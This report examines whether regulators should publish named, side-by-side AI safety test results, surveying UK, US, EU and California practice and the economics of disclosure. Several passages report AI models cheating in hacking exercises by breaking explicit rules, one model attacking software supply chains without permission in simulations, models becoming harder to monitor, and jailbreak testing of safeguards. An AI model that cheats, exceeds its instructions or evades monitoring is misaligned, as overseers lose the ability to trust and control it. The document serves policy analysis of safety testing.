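# Should regulators publish comparative safety test results of rival AI developers?

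## What a published comparison of AI safety tests would be

Several governments now test the most capable AI models for dangerous skills, weak safeguards and behaviour that nobody asked for. They have not decided how much of their findings to make public. The most open option is comparative publication, in which an authority tests several developers' models under the same conditions and publishes the results for each named model, so that anyone can compare them.

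In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government testing body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had the material for such a comparison. It had tested five large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on hacking, on chemistry and biology, and in some cases on working unsupervised. It also reported how reliably four of the five refused harmful requests. When staff asked harmful questions outright, most of the models seldom complied, though one complied with as many as 28% of a private set. Staff then tried "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse, and each of the four complied at least once in five tries on almost every question.

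AISI published these figures without naming the models, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The 28% figure was for Green. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project that ran five safety tests on 24 named models, cited this release as an example of outside testing too opaque for the public to interpret.

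Revealing which model was Green would have helped buyers, but it is not obvious how much. Green did clearly worst when staff asked plain questions, but about as badly as the others when staff attacked the models. A published table could therefore have shown a clear loser or almost no differences, depending on which tests it covered. AISI warned that its work gave no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe.

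*Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced workable attack plans in under 12 hours. GAO, which investigates for Congress, named the four products but reported their results anonymously, as Platforms A to D. Attaching names to the results would not have made them properly comparable, because two platforms were given a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the comparison between models even though the results were anonymous, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

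### Three kinds of test

People say "safety test" of three rather different things.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack, with its safeguards reduced or removed. AISI runs simulated attacks in which a model has to get through many steps in a row. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. A high score is bad news for safety, since anyone who gets hold of the model can use that skill. It also advertises the model to companies that defend networks, which want a model that understands attacks and could use a published table of hacking scores to choose one.

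A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a released model help with something its developer forbids. One measure is how long an expert needs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. A longer time indicates stronger safeguards. AISI found that for biological misuse, this time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart (AISI did not name them).

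On some tests, though, a lower score is better. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models in order to test them, publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the figure for chemical weapons requests is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A reader who sees hours, percentages and dollars in neighbouring columns has to work out whether higher or lower is safer in each.

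A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its instructions. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked, without permission, the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Gray Swan has a milder test, which counts how often a model cheats to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

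These kinds of test are harder to separate in practice than in theory. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester who wants an accurate measure of skill also has to check for bad behaviour. Definitions differ too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and treats tests of specific capabilities separately. That definition would exclude much of what AISI published in 2024.

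### Who runs them

Developers test their own models first, and they have the most at stake in the results. Anthropic uses its results to decide whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards to include. It acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means only that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

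Private evaluators such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI already publish named results, so the dispute over naming is about whether a public authority should do so too. The evaluators' independence is open to question. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the field's independence from the companies.

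Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them before and after release and passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI combines several methods because it does not trust any one alone. Automated sets of hundreds of questions give a quick reading, experts in a particular threat then probe the model at length, and experiments with human volunteers measure how much the model adds to what people can do without it. In the United States, the main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests* that the government had extended its programme of testing unreleased models to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

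AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. A regulator can compel a company to open its product to inspection, or block the product, and AISI can do neither. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that AISI could access a model only if the company agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

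The US government shows how separate the two roles can be. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, described an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days after signing it, the same administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That directive forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5*. The directive was an export-control measure, and the testers had no power to issue such an order themselves.

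The European Union has gone further towards combining the roles. Article 92 of its AI Act gives authorities the power to evaluate general-purpose models, with access to source code where they need it. The word "regulator" therefore covers bodies with very different powers. An institute that tests by invitation may lose access if it annoys a developer, which is less of a risk for an authority that can demand the model.

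### With the safeguards off, and with them on

Testers can examine a model with or without its safeguards, and a comparison that mixes the two conditions is worse than no comparison. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) gives the fullest account of this distinction. It defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses nothing. A "post-mitigation" model has been trained to refuse, or has filters on its inputs and outputs, and is normally the version the public uses. A pre-mitigation version does not always exist, because a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. The developer then has to build a "helpful-only" version specially.

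Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions. Testers test the first with its safeguards off, and it scores 70%. They test the second as sold, with its safeguards on. It refuses half the questions, answers 70% of the rest correctly, and scores 35%. In a table, the second model would appear half as capable on these questions, though the two are equally capable and one good jailbreak would get the second to answer the questions it refused.

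When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, the results from Anthropic, Google and Meta could not be compared directly because the companies had tested their models under different conditions. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for weapons knowledge but did not say how often those versions still refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. Meta said it had tested without guardrails, but its models still refused in those tests.

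Bowen and colleagues ran a small comparison of four models of the time. The companies would not share versions without safeguards, so the team estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, innocuous enough that the models almost never refused them. To test willingness to help, they rewrote questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter judged unsafe.

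| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Both o1 and GPT-4o had the dangerous knowledge, but o1 mostly withheld it, while GPT-4o gave it out half the time. Readers need both columns to see this, because o1 looks as worrying as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and as good as Claude and Gemini on compliance alone.

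The distinction matters for decisions about release and development. A model like o1 may be acceptable as a service on the company's own computers, where the safeguards stay in place, but it would be a poor candidate for release as a downloadable file, since anyone who has the file can train the refusals away. A model that knows little and refuses little is harmless for now, but its developer should fix the refusals before building a more capable one. Both columns are lower bounds, because better prompting might draw out more knowledge and someone may find a better jailbreak. The researchers offer the figures only as an illustration, and 39 requests are too few to support a firm conclusion.

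### What an authority could release

What readers learn from the same small table would depend on how it was published. An authority that held these results could publish the raw scores, ideally with the number of questions, so that readers could judge how reliable the figures are. It could also convert the scores into grades. If an A meant complying with fewer than 20% of dangerous requests, three models would get an A and GPT-4o would get a lower grade. Grades would hide small differences, which is probably good, but they would also hide the fact that someone chose the 20% cutoff.

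Grades and scores can also cover several tests at once. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A single number is easy to use, but it may average traits that should be measured separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three separate factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ considerably on these factors.

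Ranking the models in the table above by compliance would put GPT-4o last, which is fair. It would also put the other three in first, second and third place, although their scores differ by at most five percentage points, or about two questions out of 39.

A pass-or-fail result depends on where the authority sets the threshold. Both OpenAI models fail if it treats 60% on the chemistry questions as too high, but all four models pass if it allows up to 80%. Bowen and colleagues nonetheless recommend something close to pass or fail as the public minimum. Companies would say whether a model had crossed a set threshold and give the details confidentially to government institutes, which would write public summaries.

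From unnamed results, such as those AISI labelled by colour and GAO by letter, the public can learn about the state of the industry but not about any product in it. The authority can also publish nothing and speak only to the developers. It could use different forms for different tests, such as naming developers in results on safeguards and giving only pass or fail on weapons knowledge.

### Where people disagree

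Much of the disagreement over these options is about their effects. Supporters of publication expect it to make products safer through market discipline, the pressure that buyers, investors, insurers and staff put on a firm when they learn something about it. For that to work, people have to read the results and act on them, and the firm has to respond by improving the product. The firm might instead resort to gaming, which means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 that a developer could do this by training a model on the test questions or by being selective about which tests to use.

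The tests may not be reliable enough to rank developers at all, because the order can depend heavily on the attack, the threshold or a couple of questions. Publication could also reduce cooperation. AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because companies let them, and a company that expects to come last in a published ranking may stop doing so or share less.

The last dispute is over whether publication would help attackers. GAO withheld its prompts, the attack "recipes" and which platforms were tested on which scenarios, citing safety. Naming the models carries some of the same risk, because a table that shows customers which model has the weakest safeguards also shows attackers, possibly before the developer has fixed anything.

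## What governments publish now

Governments have tried most of these options. Britain's AISI started with anonymous results and now names many of the models it compares. The American testing unit, CAISI, put American and Chinese models in the same tables until the summer of 2026, then stopped publishing. The European Union and California have disclosure laws, but neither law has produced a comparison yet.

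### United Kingdom

When AISI released its results for the models it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow in May 2024, people immediately began guessing which models they were. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that nobody outside AISI knew whether it had tested the latest versions, and quoted a BBC editor who doubted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Six months later AISI stopped using colours in place of model names. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Each evaluation dealt mainly with one developer's model.

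The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, again withheld the names of models and companies from its results. Many of its charts trace the best score that any model had reached by a given date, so they show how fast the field is moving but little about which developers are behind. Where AISI did compare individual systems, it used names like "Model B". The 40-fold rise in jailbreaking time came from one such comparison, in which the first model took 10 minutes to jailbreak with a publicly known trick and Model B took more than seven hours with a newly invented one.

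AISI also found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours. It attributed the difference mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences and which of its systems it chose to protect best. A buyer would presumably want to know which companies had the weaker defences.

AISI said it left out the names because the report was meant to show trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It also withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is a good reason to leave out the methods but not obviously a reason to leave out the names. AISI cautioned that some of the versions it tested had different safeguards from the ones the public got, and this caution applies to any named result.

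In 2026 AISI began to compare models by name, starting with their hacking ability. That spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attacks and published a report on each. AISI stressed that such tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

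The same month AISI published something closer to a safety comparison of rival developers. It had set five models hacking exercises with explicit limits, and counted as cheating any action that the rules banned or that fell outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gave the rates over 475 runs each:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
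|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both Anthropic models. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as 14.1% versus 7.8%, but it could easily produce one of 11.4% versus 9.1%. AISI found no link between cheating and capability, and thinks the behaviour comes from how each developer trains its models. If so, readers can learn something from a table like this about how a developer trains its models, as well as about the models themselves.

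Later behaviour tests have been narrower. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares that model only with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, both also from OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether a competitor's model would have done better. AISI ran the tests before release and with the model's cyber filters off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI again drew on its pre-release testing to warn that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

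AISI is more guarded about safeguard results, though it sometimes names the developer when it reports a weakness. The Decoder reported that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. AISI does not appear to have published two named companies' safeguard results side by side, or to have explained why not.

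One likely reason is that AISI looks for these weaknesses in partnership with the companies, and a ranking would make that partnership awkward. Timing may also matter, because AISI can hold back a report on one company until that company has fixed the weakness, but a table of five companies would have to wait until all five had fixed theirs. AISI may also have fewer models to compare in future. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI access to new models.

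### United States: Chinese models in public

CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations and published only a few of them. Its public comparisons have focused on Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 (by a method that critics dispute), and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The reports include American models for comparison.

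Because the reports measure Chinese models against American ones, they also incidentally compare American companies with each other. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%, Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 46.9% and Kimi solved 40.0%, which put Opus 4 much closer to Kimi than to GPT-5. On the other hacking benchmark, GPT-5 and Opus 4 were about level, and both were well ahead of Kimi. CAISI's written findings dealt with how far the Chinese model lagged. CAISI also measured censorship and found that Kimi, when questioned in Chinese, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

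CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has more detail. These are three of its capability scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

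CAISI wanted to see how GLM-5.2 compared with the other models, and GLM-5.2 comes last in every row. Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads on attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads on puzzles.

CAISI also tested safeguards and named the American models it tested, which AISI has avoided doing. It ran Opus 4.8, two earlier Opus models and GPT-5.5 with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran GLM-5.2 as a downloaded file with no filters added, since that is how someone hosting the model would probably use it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without the malicious framing. CAISI showed the safeguard scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only in charts, without printing the figures.

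The report also includes favorable findings about GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking an AI agent, such as tricking it with a planted email, worked on the model.

Access partly explains why CAISI compares foreign rivals in public and domestic ones mostly in private. It can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. To measure the full capabilities of American models, it needed the developers' help, because it used versions with the outer filters disabled. But access doesn't fully explain the difference, because CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the versions of the American models that any customer can buy. It could do the same for every leading American product.

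Politics probably explains much of the rest. American industry and the government welcome findings that a Chinese model lags. But if CAISI reported that one American company's safeguards were weaker than another's, that company would lose customers, and CAISI relies on the company for early access to its models. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

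A company can consult a government safety test when choosing between GLM-5.2 and Claude, but not when choosing between Claude, Gemini and Grok. The public also hears most about the models that matter less for some risks. CAISI's own measurements show that the leading Chinese models are worse at hacking than the leading American ones, yet CAISI publishes only as much about the American models as it needs for comparison. The reports do show that a government unit with a small budget can test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together and publish the scores by name.

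### United States: the halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the basis for the voluntary federal vetting of unreleased models. The order, as quoted by Budd, told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking skills. Those agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company may have to wait for permission to see the results for its own model.

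A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Journal linked the directive to fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing internally. On June 26, Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

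CAISI then published twice more. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but cites Z.ai's market value on July 17, so this version cannot have appeared before then. On July 23, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) updated on August 12. It gives less detail about American models than the GLM-5.2 report does. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and the only American figure given for comparison is an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

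In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking why in August. This story and the July reports could both be right if the June pause exempted Chinese models at first and CAISI stopped publishing on those too after the summer. Alternatively, the first pause may have lapsed and a second one followed. The administration has not said which happened. The Kimi K3 assessment may have been a special case, because AISI co-wrote it and also published it, so the public might still have seen it if the US had refused to publish.

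The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. If named comparisons resume, readers will want to know who approved them.

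### A secret rulebook

The administration has also kept the rules of its vetting secret. It finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, according to Fortune (2026).

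Some details of the framework have leaked. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people who attended White House briefings and spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The secret process therefore covers the closed models that the leading American companies sell, but not the kind of open Chinese model that CAISI had been reporting on publicly.

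Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government is deciding which models companies may release, when and to whom, "almost entirely in secret". Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, set out the group's argument that no legislation authorises the process, and that an administration with a record of favouring and punishing companies should not run it in secret. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but they appear to have revealed very little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

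The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On October 30 the government refused all of it, despite an agreement it had struck with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the government's list of what it was holding back, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

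- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

The government argued that disclosing classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and the confidentiality of business information, because it had taken the partners' names from the companies' customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November. The Next Web made a serious argument for some of this secrecy, which is that sophisticated adversaries can learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it does not.

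The lawsuit seeks the rules of testing, not any company's results, but the two are hard to separate. If the White House announced that three named models had passed, outsiders could not tell what passing required unless the rules were also public.

### The European Union and California

The European Commission has been able to evaluate models through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Office can also demand documents from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act and request corrective measures under Article 93. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this access is necessary but not enough, because developers still largely decide what counts as safe and as a conclusive test.

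Article 78 of the Act limits what the Office can disclose. It requires everyone who applies the law to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so, and in particular to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, source code and public security. The article does not forbid naming a developer in a published test result. It is less clear whether a score the Office has produced itself could count as a company's confidential information, and a developer at the bottom of a ranking would have an incentive to argue that it does.

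The Office also cannot reliably compare developers using only what they disclose. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets the stages at which developers owe disclosure but lets them define what is relevant. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counts the model's refusals in capability tests as successes, cautiously assuming that it could have completed the tasks. If two models each complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and refuse another 20, a developer using OpenAI's rule would report 80%, while one counting only completed tasks would report 60%. Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and that each developer record what it chose, so that outsiders could at least compare the choices.

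California also relies on developers' own accounts. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators. The law lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and redact trade secrets or details that would endanger public safety. Two companies can therefore both comply without publishing results that readers can compare. FAR.AI found much the same problem when it surveyed company reports in 2025. The state also collects reports of serious incidents, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary of them in anonymous and aggregated form.

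### How close anyone has come

No regulator yet publishes a full side-by-side safety table of its own country's developers. The closest equivalents are AISI's figures on cheating and the safeguard charts in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, though neither body is a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only American developers included in each. Both companies are foreign to Britain, and AISI's cheating figures omit Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

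| Authority | What it names | What it compares | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Models in most 2026 reports on hacking and behaviour; none in the 2025 trends report | Hacking skill and cheating, across developers; safeguards, across unnamed models | Names in safeguard comparisons; methods of high-risk tests |
| US: CAISI, to August 2026 | Chinese models and the American models used as yardsticks | Capabilities, and in the GLM-5.2 report also safeguards | Most of its evaluations |
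| US: vetting under Order 14409 | Nothing | Nothing in public | The framework, the thresholds, the trusted partners and the results |
| EU: AI Office | No test results so far | Nothing in public | Trade secrets and other confidential information, under Article 78 |
| California: SB 53 | Developers, in their own reports | Nothing; each developer picks its own tests | Redacted details; company names in incident summaries |

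## The case for publishing named results side by side

A company choosing an AI model can compare prices and try each model on its own work, but safety is harder to check. Few customers can pay experts to attack a model's safeguards for hours, or run it hundreds of times to see how often it breaks the rules. The developer can do both, so it knows much more about the model's safety than its customers do. Supporters of comparative publication argue that this gap costs careful developers money and that a public authority could close it.

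### Why careful developers can't charge for safety

The economic argument starts with used cars. Akerlof pointed out in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Autor's lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), give an example. Suppose buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon, and owners of good cars won't sell for less than $1,600. If half the cars are lemons, buyers will pay at most $1,500, the average. Owners of good cars then keep them, and only lemons remain on sale.

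In Akerlof's model, cars are spread evenly across every grade, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any given price, owners offer only the cars they value below that price. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer. Since buyers can't tell the grades apart, nobody buys, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

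AI developers are unlikely to leave the market for this reason, but they do decide how much to spend on safety. Akerlof's more general point is that when buyers judge every seller by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. Imagine ten developers whose models have safety levels from 1 to 10. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they treat each as a 5.5. If the developer at level 8 spends heavily to reach 9, the average rises to 5.6. That developer pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit. It would also lose very little by cutting its safety budget.

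Akerlof noted that markets develop their own remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. A brand lets buyers retaliate against a company that let them down by no longer buying from it. The leading AI developers have famous brands, so this remedy works better for them than for an anonymous car seller. However, customers can only retaliate against faults they discover. A business will probably notice if its AI agent deletes its files, but it may never hear of it if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

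### Why developers don't close the gap themselves

The safest developer could publish its own results. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why, in theory, everyone else would then have to follow. Suppose each of the ten developers knows its own level and can prove it for free.

| Developers still silent | What buyers assume about each | Who gains by disclosing next |
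|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1 to 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | 7 |
| … | … | … |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Suppose ten developers have safety levels from 1 to 10. Developer 10 discloses because buyers would otherwise assume its level is the average, 5.5. The average of the silent developers then falls to 5, which gives developer 9 more to gain from disclosing, and the process repeats down the list. Economists call this unravelling. By the end buyers know every developer's level, including that of developer 1, which never disclosed. Autor describes the result as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, in which bad products lower the price of good ones. When sellers can prove their quality cheaply, good products lower the price of bad ones instead.

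If AI companies behaved like this, no regulator would need to publish anything. They don't, and the theory suggests several reasons.

Disclosure costs money. Suppose proving its safety level costs a developer the equivalent of two points. Developer 6 still gains by disclosing, since it ends up with 4 after costs and would get at most 3.5 by staying silent. Developer 5 would end up with 3, which is also the average of developers 1 to 5, so it gains nothing by disclosing. The bottom five all stay silent, and buyers treat each of them as a 3, including the worst.

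Published results also have to be comparable. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and Meta test under different conditions, so a good score from one puts little pressure on the others. A developer can also pick the test it does best on. Buyers may then have plenty of results from each company and still be unable to tell a strong one from a weak one.

Finally, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld depended strongly on what they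 expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

If buyers of AI are as trusting, developers 1 to 5 can all stay silent and buyers will take each of them for a 5.5. Buyers are also unlikely to get the feedback that would correct this mistake, because they rarely learn what a silent developer was hiding. A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

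An authority that tested every leading model in the same way and published all the results would deal with each of these problems. It would bear most of the cost and set the test conditions, and no developer could hide a bad result by saying nothing. It could do much of this without asking the developers if the models were already on public sale. Developers might also learn how safe their own models are. The theory assumes they already know this, which is doubtful in AI.

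### Whether incomplete results would help

No published table would measure everything that matters about safety. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial information is still useful, in an experiment with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin was cancerous. For each one, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The researchers designed the good systems to be right 90% of the time and the bad ones, called lemons, 15%. They expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

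Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score. The score was informative but flawed, because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. With six lemons among the ten systems, someone choosing at random would pick a lemon 60% of the time. Someone choosing at random from the high scorers, four good systems and two lemons, would pick a lemon a third of the time. With nine lemons, three of the four high scorers would be lemons.

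Participants mostly avoided the low-scoring systems and made better decisions when there were three or six lemons, but benefited less when there were nine. The scores helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. This is good evidence that an imperfect table can help buyers, but in the experiment a low score always meant a bad system. In a real safety test, a decent model could score badly because the testers used a different version or got lucky with an attack.

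The experiment gives less support to another common argument for independent testing, that it would make people more willing to use AI. Hatheway (2026) makes this argument in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, citing a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. Erlei and colleagues found that showing accuracy scores didn't change how often people used the systems. A group of 30 participants with full information could see which system was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions. Published results seem more likely to affect which model people choose than whether they use one.

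### How a table could make models safer

Publishing the results could improve safety in two ways, which *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes in health care. In "selection", people use the results to choose between providers. In "change", providers use them to improve what they do. Berwick and colleagues thought neither worked reliably at the time, because the people choosing lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation to use the data, and providers often lacked the capacity to change.

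AI developers may be better at changing. For instance, OpenAI updated its defences after AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. AISI can tell a developer about a weakness privately, but the main benefit of publication is that it gives the developer more reason to fix it. A developer publicly ranked last has to explain itself to investors, journalists and its own staff, even if no customer leaves. It also learns that a competitor did better on the same test, which makes it harder to argue that the problem is unsolvable.

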